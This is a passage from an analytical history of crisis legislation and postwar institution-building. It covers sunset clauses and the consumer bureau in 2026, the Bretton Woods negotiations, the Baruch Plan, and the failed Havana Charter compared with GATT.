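Romano proposes that each crisis law expire after some years unless a panel of experts reviews it and Congress then votes to keep it. The legal scholars John Coffee and Brett McDonnell object that the industry could then end a law by persuading Congress to do nothing. Coffee thinks regulation is strict just after a crisis and weakens as memories fade, so the expiry date would fall when regulation is near its weakest. Romano answers that a public review and fast voting procedures would prevent this. The PATRIOT Act gives some reason for doubt, because Congress renewed it in 2006 with little of the information it needed. However, that law had no independent panel.

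### The consumer bureau in 2026

Congress loosened parts of Dodd–Frank in 2018, which shows the Act could be revised. The consumer bureau has changed far more since 2025, because of new leadership rather than a new law.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (December 1, 2026) that the bureau had closed 83 percent of its ongoing examinations of financial firms and dropped 57 percent of its enforcement cases. It had opened one new case under its new priorities, compared with between 8 and 56 a year previously. Its staff fell by almost 40 percent between January 2025 and July 2026, and litigation has delayed a plan to cut the workforce by 67 percent. The bureau says the changes reduce the burden on business and respect the limits of its legal authority.

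Russell Vought, then the bureau's acting director, told a House committee in July 2026 that the bureau should not "exist in its current form", according to Law360's *'Bind Our Agency'*. The president's nominee to lead the bureau later said he had an "open mind" about how many staff it needs, Law360 reported in *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*.

In 2014, Romano feared that nobody could control a bureau with one director and its own source of money. That design protected the bureau from Congress's power over spending, but it also let a hostile director reverse its work without persuading fellow commissioners. However, in September 2026 a federal judge ruled that the administration's 2025 attempt to halt the bureau's funding was unlawful and unconstitutional, and two other judges had already reached similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt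 to halt CFPB funding*). Opponents who failed to stop the bureau in 2010 have not abolished it, but they have stopped much of its work.

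## The Bretton Woods agreements of 1944

In July 1944, during the Second World War, delegates from 44 countries met for three weeks in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and approved the charters of two new institutions. The International Monetary Fund would supervise exchange rates and help governments that ran short of foreign currency. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development, now known as the World Bank, would finance rebuilding and development. The Fund's charter required far more of its members than the nuclear accident conventions of 1986 did, because it limited what a government could do with its own currency.

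The 44 governments agreed on this complex text in only three weeks, but British and American officials had been working on it since 1941. Most of the other delegates arrived to find the main questions settled.

### What went wrong between the wars

Under the gold standard, a government fixed the value of its currency in gold. A country that bought more abroad than it sold could not lower its exchange rate to make its exports cheaper. Its prices and wages had to fall instead, usually with heavy unemployment. Britain returned to gold in 1925, with miserable results, and left it in 1931.

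In the 1930s some governments let their currencies float or devalued them to undercut competitors, while others restricted purchases of foreign currency or formed trading blocs. The economist John Maynard Keynes, who wrote the British plan, said the world had tried "all the alternative false approaches to the solution" (quoted in Ikenberry 1993, *The Political Origins of Bretton Woods*). Keynes and the American planners wanted stable exchange rates that a country could still change without wrecking its own economy or its neighbours'.

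### How the Fund and the Bank would work

The Fund's charter, printed in the U.S. Statutes at Large as *Articles of Agreement of the International Monetary Fund* (1945), has 20 numbered articles and five schedules. Each member would set a par value, an official value for its currency in gold or US dollars. It then had to keep everyday exchange rates with other members' currencies within 1 percent of the official rate.

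A government could propose a new par value only to correct a "fundamental disequilibrium", which the charter does not define. If a currency started at one dollar, the Fund had to accept a cut to as low as 90 cents. The Fund could object to a further cut, down to 80 cents, but had to answer within 72 hours if the government asked it to. It could take longer to answer on larger cuts. If the Fund agreed that a change was necessary, it could not refuse because it disliked the country's social or political policies. A government that devalued over the Fund's objection could lose access to the Fund's money and eventually its membership.

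Each member of the International Monetary Fund contributed a quota. It paid in gold a quarter of the quota or a tenth of its gold and dollar reserves, whichever was less, and paid the rest in its own currency. The quotas totaled $8.8 billion, including $2.75 billion from the United States.

A country short of dollars could draw them from the Fund, buying them with its own currency, and later had to buy that currency back. Its purchases could raise the Fund's holdings of its currency by no more than 25 percent of its quota in any twelve months, and the holdings could not exceed 200 percent of the quota. A member that had paid a quarter of its quota in gold began with the holdings at 75 percent, so it could draw 125 percent of its quota over five years. Britain, with a quota of $1.3 billion, could draw $325 million a year and about $1.6 billion in total. In *Bretton Woods*, a talk given in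 November 1944, the Federal Reserve's research director, Goldenweiser, reported that Britain expected a shortfall of $1 billion a year for some years.

Quotas also determined votes. Each member had 250 votes plus one for every $100,000 of its quota, which gave the United States 27,750. If all 44 countries had joined, the United States would have held 28 percent of the 99,000 votes, enough to block any decision that required a four-fifths majority, such as a change in quotas.

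The charter's central rule on trade payments barred members from restricting them without the Fund's approval. Few countries could have met this obligation in 1945, so the charter let members keep their wartime restrictions for a transitional period with no fixed end date. After five years, members had to consult the Fund about any restrictions they still had. The Fund could press a country to remove its restrictions and could eventually cut off its access to the Fund's resources. The charter also excluded war debts and reconstruction from the Fund's work.

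The Bank was simpler. According to Goldenweiser, it would have capital of $9.1 billion, lend up to a fifth of this directly, and use the rest to guarantee private loans. It was meant to support productive projects that could not get private credit on reasonable terms.

### From two plans to one text

Planning for the agreements began after a failed negotiation in the summer of 1941. Keynes had gone to Washington to negotiate the terms of American wartime aid. The State Department wanted Britain to promise to dismantle imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within the British Empire, and Keynes objected strongly. That autumn he turned to a plan for an international body that would handle countries' surpluses and deficits. In December, Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau asked Harry Dexter White, the department's leading international economist, to design a monetary fund for the Allies.

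Keynes proposed a Clearing Union that could create $25 billion to $30 billion of a new international currency called bancor. Countries with deficits could overdraw their accounts, and countries with surpluses had to accept bancor in payment. The Union would also tax large surpluses, so that creditors would share the burden of correcting imbalances. White's fund was much smaller. Members would pay in fixed amounts, and a creditor could lose no more than it had subscribed. The difference mattered because everyone expected the United States to be the main creditor.

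White had a recent model to draw on. American officials had designed an Inter-American Bank with weighted voting, short-term help for countries with payments problems, and long-term development loans, though Congress never approved its charter. Schuler reports in *Review of Two New Books on Bretton Woods* that the political scientist Eric Helleiner treats this proposal as a dry run for the IMF and especially for the World Bank.

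| Date | Step | What it settled |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 and early 1942 | Keynes and White draft separate plans | Both include an international institution, adjustable exchange rates and short-term credit |
| 1943 | Both governments publish their plans and hold talks in Washington | In September, Britain gives up unlimited obligations for creditors |
| April 1944 | British and American experts issue a Joint Statement | The principles of the Fund |
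| June 1944 | Experts meet in Atlantic City | Draft articles for the Fund, and a place for the Bank on the agenda |
| July 1–22, 1944 | The conference at Bretton Woods | Quotas, final wording and clauses for particular countries |

The British concession of September 1943 was the turning point. Lionel Robbins, an economist in the British delegation, later wrote that the rest was "a compromise between essentially friendly negotiators". The compromise mostly followed White's plan, but Britain won more freedom to change exchange rates. At Atlantic City, Keynes had instructions to protect each country's final say over its own exchange rate, and the final text preserved it.

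Plans for the Bank were less advanced. The invitation to Bretton Woods mentioned only "possibly a bank", and Britain told the Americans at Atlantic City that it favoured creating one.

Other governments, including Canada, France and China, had also written plans but had little part in the Joint Statement. Washington asked the Soviet Union to approve it without having involved Soviet experts in the drafting. John Odell, an international relations scholar who commented on Ikenberry's chapter, calls this bargaining method "bilateral-first", meaning that two dominant powers agree and then bring in everyone else.

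The issues left for July were mostly each country's share and its particular worries. The Soviet Union rejected a proposed quota of $800 million and got $1.2 billion. It also got a clause letting it change the ruble's value when this did not affect other members' trade. China secured a provision for Bank loans not tied to a specific project. India wanted help converting its large holdings of British pounds into dollars, but Britain refused.

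Settling these details was still hard work. Delegates met in committees by day, and clerks worked through the night to copy changes that sometimes weren't ready until two or three in the morning. Conway's *Seeing the Woods for the Trees* describes a Chicago banker in the American delegation bursting into tears during a session.

### What the delegates understood

Keynes later remarked that the delegates had signed the agreement before they read it. This is plausible, since drafting ran overnight and the hotel insisted that everyone leave by July 24. But the delegates signed only the conference's Final Act on July 22, which did not commit any government to join. Each government still had to accept the agreements under its own law.

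Other evidence suggests that more reading would not have been enough. Goldenweiser had spent a year or two on the preparations and attended the conference, but he told an audience of bank directors that autumn, "I am not too familiar myself with all of the provisions." He found the legal language difficult, and he incorrectly told the directors that countries had five years to abolish exchange controls, when the charter only required them to consult the Fund after that time.

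The British delegation's only lawyer, on loan from the Foreign Office, found "the financial stuff very hard to understand". The lawyer helped to draft Article VIII, on restrictions and convertibility, but both the lawyer and Keynes were later unsure what it meant. The monetary historian L. S. Pressnell explains that Britain feared having to exchange the pounds that other countries had accumulated during the war. The delegation had instructions to limit this duty to pounds that a country had both acquired recently and needed for current payments. The final text joined the two conditions with "or", so either was enough.

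After returning home, Keynes worried about the article for months and considered advising the government to reject the whole agreement. An assurance from Edward Bernstein, White's assistant, helped settle the matter, but not until mid-1945. A very small change in wording had large effects that even an expert could miss, as with the PATRIOT Act's "a significant purpose".

Davenport-Hines notes that some delegates were at a disadvantage because they did not speak English, the conference language. According to a confidential Soviet account quoted by Conway, White pushed the clause on the ruble through so quickly that most delegations present did not grasp its substance.

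The governments still had a second chance to study the text. Britain used it to obtain clarifications, whereas members of the U.S. House had no time to seek any before voting on the PATRIOT Act.

### How the dollar entered the text

The early drafts measured some reserves and payments in "gold and convertible exchange", meaning gold and currencies that holders could freely exchange. The final text refers to gold and US dollars. Two historians of the conference, Armand Van Dormael and Benn Steil, present the change as White's manoeuvre to put the dollar at the centre of the world monetary system without the British noticing. On the morning of July 13, White told American colleagues that they would "either fish or cut bait" at that afternoon's meeting. The change came up at the meeting and went into the text at a late-night drafting session.

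Conway used the conference transcripts to challenge this account. An Indian delegate asked what the vague phrase meant, and Dennis Robertson, a British economist, proposed replacing it with dollars. Robertson probably wanted to stop India from claiming later that the pound was a convertible currency. He pressed for the change again that night and the next morning. Conway found no sign of a secret plan in the records of the American delegation's private meetings. One briefing paper for Morgenthau did use "dollars", but apparently to keep the explanation simple.

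This is convincing evidence about who made the proposal. It does not show that White disliked the result, and his remark that morning suggests some interest in the outcome. Conway is probably right that the wording mattered less than historians have assumed. The dollar was the only major currency that people could freely convert, so it would have dominated either way.

### Shared ideas or American power?

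Ikenberry argues that power and economic interests explain why the postwar economy was fairly open, but not why it took this form or why the British and American governments agreed. Ikenberry credits both to a group of economists from the two countries who held similar views. They wanted stable and convertible currencies, international reserves to help countries with temporary deficits, and international supervision that left room for full employment at home.

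These economists first moved the talks from trade, where the State Department and Britain were stuck, to money. Their plan then gave politicians a position between the old gold standard and closed trading blocs. Supporters of economic planning could see it as planning on a world scale, and free traders as a step towards open trade. The plan worked much like the "coalition magnets" that Hannah and colleagues describe.

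Steil's interpretation is much harsher. As Schuler summarises it, Bretton Woods was a nearly pure exercise in power politics, in which American officials used the negotiations to reduce Britain's influence. There is good evidence for this too. White's plan prevailed on the size of the Fund, the limits on creditors and the rejection of bancor. Morgenthau told colleagues during the conference that New York would be the world's financial centre and that the United States had the advantage and should take it.

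The United States was just as powerful in the trade talks as in the monetary talks, yet Britain would not give up imperial preference, so power alone can't explain why the monetary talks succeeded. A shared outlook among economists may not fully explain the difference either. In late 1943, after experts had made progress on trade, politicians in both countries retreated under pressure from farmers and other groups. Keynes thought the monetary plan benefited from being "so damn boring" by comparison. If so, the plan's complexity helped by making it harder for opponents to see what they stood to lose.

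Ikenberry (1992) made an earlier version of the argument in *A World Economy Restored*, and wrote that it would be undermined by, among other things, a finding that leaders already had clear ideas and had simply hired experts who shared them. The evidence on this is mixed. Morgenthau recruited economists sympathetic to the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of economic reform, and kept conservative monetary experts at a distance. But he disliked Keynes's ideas on government spending, so the experts were not merely repeating their employer's opinions.

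The role of gold is also hard to reconcile with Ikenberry's account. Bitsen points out in *Engineering of Global Monetary Orders* that economists were already turning away from gold, yet the agreement gave it a central place. Keynes's larger and less gold-centred plan lost. When the experts disagreed about money, the richer country usually got its way.

Steil's account leaves out too much as well. Britain gained safeguards for its domestic policies, and Helleiner shows that poorer countries also influenced the text. The Americans had practical reasons to make concessions, since an organisation that other governments thought Washington controlled would have had little legitimacy. American power seems to explain how most of the disputes between Britain and the United States were settled. The economists' shared outlook better explains why there was a detailed text to negotiate, and why it protected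 full employment.

Odell cautions that elite consensus does not always change policy. In the late 1960s, an international group of experts supported more flexible exchange rates, but governments did not adopt their plan. Perhaps too few of those experts worked inside governments, whereas Keynes and White wrote their governments' proposals.

### The campaign in Congress

Roosevelt remembered that the Senate had rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and put members of Congress from both parties in the American delegation. One of them, the Republican Jesse Wolcott, helped negotiate the quotas and later spoke in favor of the agreements in the House. Approval was still uncertain in March 1945, when the chairman of the House Banking Committee told Morgenthau that most of its members opposed the bill.

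There was almost no public opinion to appeal to. Around the time of the conference, the government sent interviewers to ask Americans about it. One of these interviewers reported that "not one in a thousand" knew it had taken place, and that most people thought it had something to do with fuel.

The Treasury responded with a large publicity campaign. It hired a public relations specialist and helped journalists write radio scripts and articles, including one in *Collier's* magazine called "Bretton Woods or World War III". A retailers' federation wrote to 1.8 million stores. By mid-May, letters to Congress heavily favoured the agreements. Before the vote, this campaign, like the one for civilian control of atomic energy, had reduced a technical text to a question that anyone could answer.

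Critics offered simpler alternatives. The economist John Williams favoured starting with the main currencies, above all the dollar and the pound, and letting other countries join later. Williams (1945) argued in *The Bretton Woods Agreements* that the Fund should be adopted only if there was progress on Britain's special problems. Many bankers preferred to build everything around the Bank, with the Fund as an appendix. Countries would then have applied for loans case by case, instead of having a claim to a stated amount under fixed rules.

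Goldenweiser replied that a deal between two countries would be unfair to the others, and that governments needed to know in advance how much help they could expect. The complex plan competed with simpler ones and won, but the competition was uneven because the administration distrusted the bankers, controlled the proposal before Congress and already had the support of 44 delegations.

The bill spent 78 days in committee, according to Time. The House then debated it for two days, and members of the Banking Committee did almost all the talking (FRASER, *Debate on Bretton Woods Agreements*, 1945). On June 7, the House passed it by 345 to 18 (Federal Reserve Board, 1945). The lopsided vote suggests that most members were relying on the committee's judgement.

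Morgenthau had accepted some changes to win votes. In a letter to the chairman of the Federal Reserve, he credited much of the Republican support to the chairman's idea of an advisory council (U.S. Treasury, 1945). The Senate approved its version by 61 to 16, and the House accepted this version without debate on July 20 (FRASER, 1945). The bill became law on July 31. The administration had asked for an ordinary law instead of consent to a treaty, so it did not need two-thirds of the Senate, although it got more than that.

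### Britain accepts and the Soviet Union stays out

British politicians were much less enthusiastic. When the House of Commons debated the Joint Statement in May 1944, members' hostility to the United States sickened Keynes. Conservatives feared another rigid exchange rate like the one of 1925, and many in the Labour Party feared that the Fund would stop governments from protecting jobs.

Britain approved the agreements because it needed dollars. In December 1945, the United States agreed to lend it $3.75 billion. The British government asked Parliament to approve the loan and Bretton Woods together, which avoided a separate debate on the agreements. Pressnell describes the loan as even more unpopular than Bretton Woods but almost impossible to refuse. Labour members resented having to join the Fund to get American credit.

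This is the clearest case of American power deciding an outcome, and it came after the negotiators had finished. The loan also took away much of the time that the Fund's charter had given Britain to make the pound convertible, by requiring convertibility by mid-July 1947. Britain suspended convertibility soon afterwards in a financial crisis, which immobilised about 40 percent of the Fund's main resources.

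The Soviet Union had won a larger quota and its clause on the ruble, and it signed the Final Act. Bernstein said at a 1991 conference that after the war the Soviets asked the United States for a $10 billion loan, turned down an offer of $1 billion, and then decided not to join the Fund. Schuler adds that Soviet leaders did not want to disclose economic data. The charter required members to report their gold holdings and production, among much else.

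The two explanations are compatible, since the Soviet Union might have agreed to disclosure in return for a large loan. The clauses that the Americans had accepted to please the Soviet delegation did not persuade the country to join, but they remained in the charter.

### How much time pressure was there?

The planners knew their opportunity would not last. White told colleagues that within a few years of the war's end, nobody would be able to get such an agreement "any more than you could fly". The war had brought economists into government, disrupted the old arrangements, and left one country, the United States, rich enough to finance new arrangements.

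Officials spent most of this period preparing. About 31 months passed between Morgenthau's request to White and the end of the conference, and another 17 before the Fund's charter took effect. No bank panic or attack forced them to choose within days, and governments could manage their currencies with wartime controls in the meantime. Bretton Woods is therefore weak evidence about how legislators or diplomats would handle a complicated proposal in an emergency, but better evidence that officials can use a long crisis to plan for its end.

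The conference was hurried mainly because the hotel had another booking, for the American Bankers Association, which was trying to defeat the agreement. The haste seems to have caused mistakes and poorly understood clauses, but not to have changed the main design, which the British and American governments had settled beforehand.

Delegating decisions to the Fund made the remaining mistakes easier to manage. Conway believes White and Bernstein deliberately kept much of the text vague because specific rules would create more points of conflict. Goldenweiser said at the time that rigid rules written so far ahead would be unworkable and would have prevented agreement. The charter let the Fund's directors decide what a disputed provision meant, and a member could appeal only to the Fund's board of governors. But the quotas and borrowing limits were exact, and Conway notes that Fund officials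 later had to bend many of the detailed rules.

Governments also postponed the hardest obligation, which was to make their currencies convertible for trade. Many Western European countries did not do this until the late 1950s, according to the Carnegie Endowment. A government that accepted the charter in 1945 could therefore largely choose when to meet that obligation.

Most governments faced only one deadline: December 31, 1945, the last day to become an original member. Of the 33 countries that Statutes at Large lists as having accepted the charter, 27 did so in the last six days of that year. By then they could no longer bargain over the text and only had to decide whether to join.

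## Detailed plans that failed: the Baruch Plan and the International Trade Organization

The planners of Bretton Woods expected a third institution, the International Trade Organization (ITO), to join the Fund and the Bank and set rules on tariffs and import quotas. Delegates from 53 countries signed its charter in Havana in March 1948, but the organisation never came into being. The Baruch Plan, the international counterpart to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also failed. It would have given a new international authority control of the world's uranium and every plant that could make material for a bomb.

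Both plans were detailed, had the American government's backing and followed the same war as the packages that succeeded. If they also had the features that seem to explain those successes, those features can't be enough to get a plan adopted.

### The Acheson–Lilienthal report

In December 1945 the Soviet Union agreed to an American proposal for a United Nations commission on atomic energy. It insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. The Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* points out that the Soviet Union had a veto in the Council and so could stop anything it disliked.

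Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary, to prepare the American position. The committee passed the work to five consultants, led by David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power and development agency. They started on January 23, 1946, and in a little over seven weeks finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

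The consultants first considered banning atomic bombs and sending inspectors to look for cheating, but they unanimously rejected the idea. Fuel for a power station and explosive for a bomb come from the same raw materials and, for much of the process, the same kinds of plant. A country could therefore do most of the work towards a bomb legally, and inspectors would have to judge what it intended to do next.

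There were also practical objections to relying on inspection. A single plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors to check on people as well as meters. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want this dreary work, and thought that an agency that only policed others would soon fall behind the technology. Each country would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

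*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed to take all the dangerous work away from governments. An Atomic Development Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, enrich the uranium, run the reactors that made plutonium and do all research on atomic explosives (Atomic Archive, chapter on the Authority's functions). Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and power reactors that ran on "denatured" fuel, which contains an additive that makes it unsuitable for bombs until someone removes it. A country that seized the fuel from one such power reactor might need two or three years to make a few bombs.

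This arrangement would have made cheating much easier to recognise. Nobody would have had to work out what a uranium mine was for, because any mine outside the Authority's control would have been illegal and a warning sign. A short treaty can leave most of the difficulty to the people who carry it out. The plan was far more complicated than a ban, but its central rule was easier to enforce.

The consultants called their work "a place to begin" and left many questions open, including how to win over other countries and when the United States would stop making bombs. Acheson's committee estimated that sharing the information needed just to discuss the plan might save a well-equipped rival up to a year of a five-year bomb programme.

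### What Baruch added

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old adviser to several presidents, to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch wanted to write a new proposal and resented having to work from a report that was already public, but after months of argument he accepted most of it. The one major change was on enforcement. According to the Department of Energy, the consultants had left out any mention of punishment to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union.

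Punishment was central to Baruch's plan. His speech of June 14, 1946, reprinted in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences, including possessing a bomb and interfering with the Authority's work. Under the United Nations Charter, the Security Council could punish a country only if all five great powers agreed. Baruch wanted to abolish this veto for the five offences, on the grounds that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working.

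The veto clause might not have achieved much. In its first report, adopted that December, the commission recognised that a grave violation might give other countries a right to act in self-defence, which they could do without the Security Council's permission. Punishing a great power for building a bomb would probably have meant war under any voting rule.

### The Soviet alternative

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a much simpler plan. Countries would agree not to make, keep or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months. They would later discuss how to check compliance. The United Nations' *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (1946) is three pages long, about the length of Paulson's first draft of the bank rescue. Papers Past's *Russian Plan for Control* reported that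 in July Gromyko called his plan practical compared with other countries' proposals.

The Soviet draft was easy to understand, but only the United States had bombs to destroy. The United States would have had to give them up before anyone could check whether other countries were building their own, and it refused. Like the one-sentence clause on weapons accidents that governments rejected after Chernobyl, the Soviet draft was short but put most of the burden on a country whose consent it needed.

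Cables from Stalin's files, described in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, show that the Soviet position shifted slightly over the next six months, although the Department of Energy says that neither side showed the least inclination to change its position. In October, a Soviet scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned Moscow that its position was weak because it appeared to oppose any verification. In November, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, proposed adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved.

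This was probably a tactical change. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up. In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that Moscow wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control.

### The votes of December 1946

On December 14, a General Assembly committee unanimously approved a resolution on reducing armaments that used much of Molotov's wording. It urged the Security Council to speed up its work on keeping atomic weapons out of national forces. Countries that could not agree on a control system could still support the resolution because it did not require them to accept one.

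On December 30, the Atomic Energy Commission voted ten to none to adopt a report that followed the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained. *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* (Kihss, 1946), in the *New York Herald Tribune*, described an 85-page document on which the only major disagreement was the veto. Gromyko had even accepted that inspectors could make routine decisions by majority vote.

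Kihss called the result a triumph for the American plan, but the commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. By early 1947 the plan had effectively failed. The talks continued until November 1949, by which time the Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan's failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. The American and Soviet governments distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world, and by mid-1946 American officials had lost whatever hope they had. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, also faults the Americans for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to Soviet needs. Oppenheimer later dismissed Baruch's version as "a negotiating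 position, not a basis for agreement".

That quotation comes from Summerscales's *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026), which says the Soviets had been cautiously interested in the Acheson–Lilienthal report before they rejected Baruch's version. They might have received the original more warmly, but it would still have put foreign managers in charge of Soviet uranium mines and reactors, so it is hard to believe Stalin would have signed it.

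None of these explanations depends on the plan's length. Still, the American and Soviet proposals are the closest test of the simplicity advantage in any of these cases, because they addressed the same danger and were presented to the same commission within a week of each other. Ten of the twelve countries backed the long American plan, and the short Soviet plan did not become the commission's policy. But most of the ten were friendly to the United States and might have backed whatever it proposed. Neither plan won the agreement of the rival power, which it needed most.

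### How the Havana Charter grew

The trade negotiations began much as the monetary ones had. In 1942, in return for American wartime aid, Britain promised to work towards lower tariffs and an end to discrimination in trade. The British economist James Meade then designed a commercial union to go with Keynes's currency plan, and Meade's proposal became the framework for British and American talks in autumn 1943. By the end of 1945, the two governments had agreed on a set of joint proposals (Toye, *The International Trade Organization*). Britain had to accept them to get its American loan.

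At Bretton Woods, an agreement of this kind had settled most of the main questions before other countries arrived, but in the trade talks it did not hold. Eighteen countries discussed a draft charter in London in late 1946, 23 discussed it in Geneva in 1947, and 56 came to Havana that November. At each stage, more governments wanted exceptions.

The hardest dispute was over import quotas. India, Brazil, China and others wanted to use quotas to protect new industries. In London the Americans drafted a chapter that allowed this if the ITO approved each case in advance. Most of the countries at Havana considered themselves underdeveloped, and many refused to ask for permission. They complained that rich countries had written themselves exemptions for hard times, while poor countries had none for development.

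The Americans eventually offered a take-it-or-leave-it package of concessions. Article 13 would have required the ITO to approve quotas automatically on many goods if a case met any one of several conditions, such as the industry having started between 1939 and 1948. Article 15 would have let neighbouring countries give each other lower tariffs to help development, subject to agreed standards. Britain opposed much of this, partly because quotas would hurt its exports, but was almost alone.

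Britain wanted exceptions too. After its attempt to make the pound convertible failed in the summer of 1947, it asked to keep discriminating against some countries' goods until 1952. This made the Americans' position harder to defend, because poorer countries could cite Britain's difficulties to support their own demands.

The finished charter had nine chapters and about a hundred articles. Besides tariffs and quotas, it covered employment, economic development, foreign investment, business monopolies and agreements to stabilise commodity prices. Each member country would have one vote and could take disputes to the International Court of Justice for a binding decision.

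### Opposition from both sides

The exceptions helped the Americans collect 53 signatures, much as tax breaks had helped collect votes for the bank rescue of 2008. But in 2008 the concessions went to the people who voted on the bill. In Havana they went to foreign governments, and the Americans then had to defend the result to senators and companies at home who had gained nothing.

Protectionists disliked the charter because they expected an international "superstate" to interfere with American tariffs. Will Clayton, the chief American negotiator at Havana, argued that other countries would drop their quotas and currency controls as they recovered from the war. Senator Eugene Millikin, who had defended strict patent rules in the atomic energy bill, told him that the world was moving towards state socialism.

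Business groups that wanted freer trade also opposed the charter. The National Association of Manufacturers thought a trade organisation was desirable, but that this one had so many exceptions it would do more harm than good. American companies had asked for rules to protect their foreign investments. The charter said only that governments seizing property must do so on "just", "reasonable" or "appropriate" terms, which could be read as weaker protection than companies already had. Parts of the labour movement also opposed the charter. Dozens of prominent businessmen campaigned for it, without much success.

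Clayton's deputy, Clair Wilcox, had a good answer to the critics but couldn't use it in public. In May 1948 he told a private meeting that the charter was very one-sided, because it would stop other countries from doing things they were doing or wanted to do, but would stop the United States only from doing things it had no intention of doing. Senators might have liked this argument, but the other governments also had to ratify the charter, and they would not have done so if they thought it was a bad bargain.

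In polls from 1947 and 1948, 59 percent of Americans agreed that an organisation to increase world trade was important, though only about a third had heard of the trade programmes that already existed. As with Bretton Woods and civilian control of atomic energy, the public faced a simple question and answered it favourably, but the International Trade Organization still failed. Toye thinks the administration's publicity was substantial and doubts that more would have changed the outcome.

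On April 28, more than a year after the signing in Havana, Truman (1949) asked Congress to authorise membership. By then Clayton and the charter's other main supporters had left the State Department. Acheson, now secretary of state, spoke in favour of the charter but without Clayton's conviction. The Korean War began in June 1950 and took up Congress's time, and in December the administration announced that it would stop seeking approval. Congress never voted on the charter. Most other governments had been waiting for the United States, so they dropped it too.

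### How the General Agreement avoided Congress

The 23 governments drafting the charter in Geneva in 1947 also bargained over tariffs. They wrote the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) to govern trade until the ITO could take over. It covered roughly the same topics as one of the charter's nine chapters.

Two legal arrangements allowed the Truman administration to join without asking Congress. The first was the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act of 1934, which let the president cut American tariffs by up to half, item by item, through agreements with other countries. Congress had first passed it for a three-year term and kept renewing it, so in 1947 the administration already had the authority to make the cuts.

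The remaining rules in GATT might still have conflicted with American laws, which only Congress could change, so governments used a Protocol of Provisional Application. *From GATT to WTO* explains that a country joining under the protocol had to follow GATT's rules only as far as its existing laws allowed. The United States could therefore accept the agreement without changing its laws. GATT was legally neither a treaty nor an organisation, yet it remained the basis of world trade rules until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995.

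The narrow agreement, GATT, lasted almost half a century, and the broad charter never took effect. This is weaker evidence for the simplicity advantage than it looks, because GATT also differed in two other ways. It did not need a vote, and it required less of its members, since it left their existing laws alone and governments could easily ignore its procedure for settling disputes. Any of these differences could explain why GATT lasted. The evidence is strongest for the lack of a vote, because the charter failed at the approval step that GATT skipped.

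### Comparing the failures with the successes

The table sets the Baruch Plan beside the Atomic Energy Act, and the Havana Charter beside the Bretton Woods agreements.

| | Baruch Plan | Atomic Energy Act | Havana Charter | Bretton Woods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Seven weeks for the consultants' report, then three months for Baruch's version | War Department work from 1944, and a rival bill from late 1945 | Autumn 1943 to March 1948 | Late 1941 to July 1944 |
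| Delegated power | A world monopoly on dangerous materials and plants | A national monopoly on much the same things | Judging requests for exceptions | Judging changes in exchange rates, and lending |
| Agreement among those who mattered | None between the United States and the Soviet Union | Broad agreement on a government monopoly, but a long dispute over military influence | Weak between Britain and the United States by 1948, and weak within the United States | Strong between British and American experts |
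| Distance from the shock | 312 days from Hiroshima to Baruch's speech, and 511 to the vote | 360 days from Hiroshima to the president's signature | Two and a half years from the end of the war to signing, and over three and a half to Congress | Text agreed and approved by Congress before the war ended |
| Consent required | All five great powers, then approval in each country | Both chambers of Congress and the president | Each government, including a vote in Congress | Each government, including a vote in Congress |

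The Baruch Plan and the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 together weaken the idea that delegation gets a complex package adopted. Both gave a new body exclusive control of dangerous materials and wide freedom to decide what counted as dangerous. Congress was willing to give this power to five American commissioners appointed by the president, but the Soviet Union would not give it to an international authority in which it expected to be outnumbered. Delegation seems to help only when the people giving up a decision trust whoever will make it.

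Congress passed an equally intricate scheme for the same technology in the summer of 1946, so the comparison gives little support to the view that the Baruch Plan failed because it was too complicated. But Congress's scheme was a national law and the Baruch Plan would have bound rival powers, so the two differ in too many ways to show how much prior drafting or speed mattered. The comparison also can't separate the effect of elite consensus from the effect of whose consent was required, because the Soviet Union was the main government that disagreed and the plan needed its consent.

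Delay is an unlikely explanation for the Baruch Plan's failure. Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations about seven weeks before Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, while Congress was still debating the law. The Spectator (1946) was already referring that June to "the first shock of horror of ten months ago", but the same delay did not stop Congress from passing the domestic law.

Comparing the Havana Charter with Bretton Woods is more useful, because the same two governments led both negotiations, which began within about two years of each other. The comparison weakens the argument that prior drafting explains why packages pass. Officials worked on the Charter for more than four years, longer than on Bretton Woods, and the extra time let more governments add exceptions. The formal requirements for approval in Washington were probably no stricter. Truman asked Congress to authorise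 membership, which suggests an ordinary law like the one for Bretton Woods rather than a treaty needing two-thirds of the Senate. The Democrats had also regained control of Congress in the 1948 elections.

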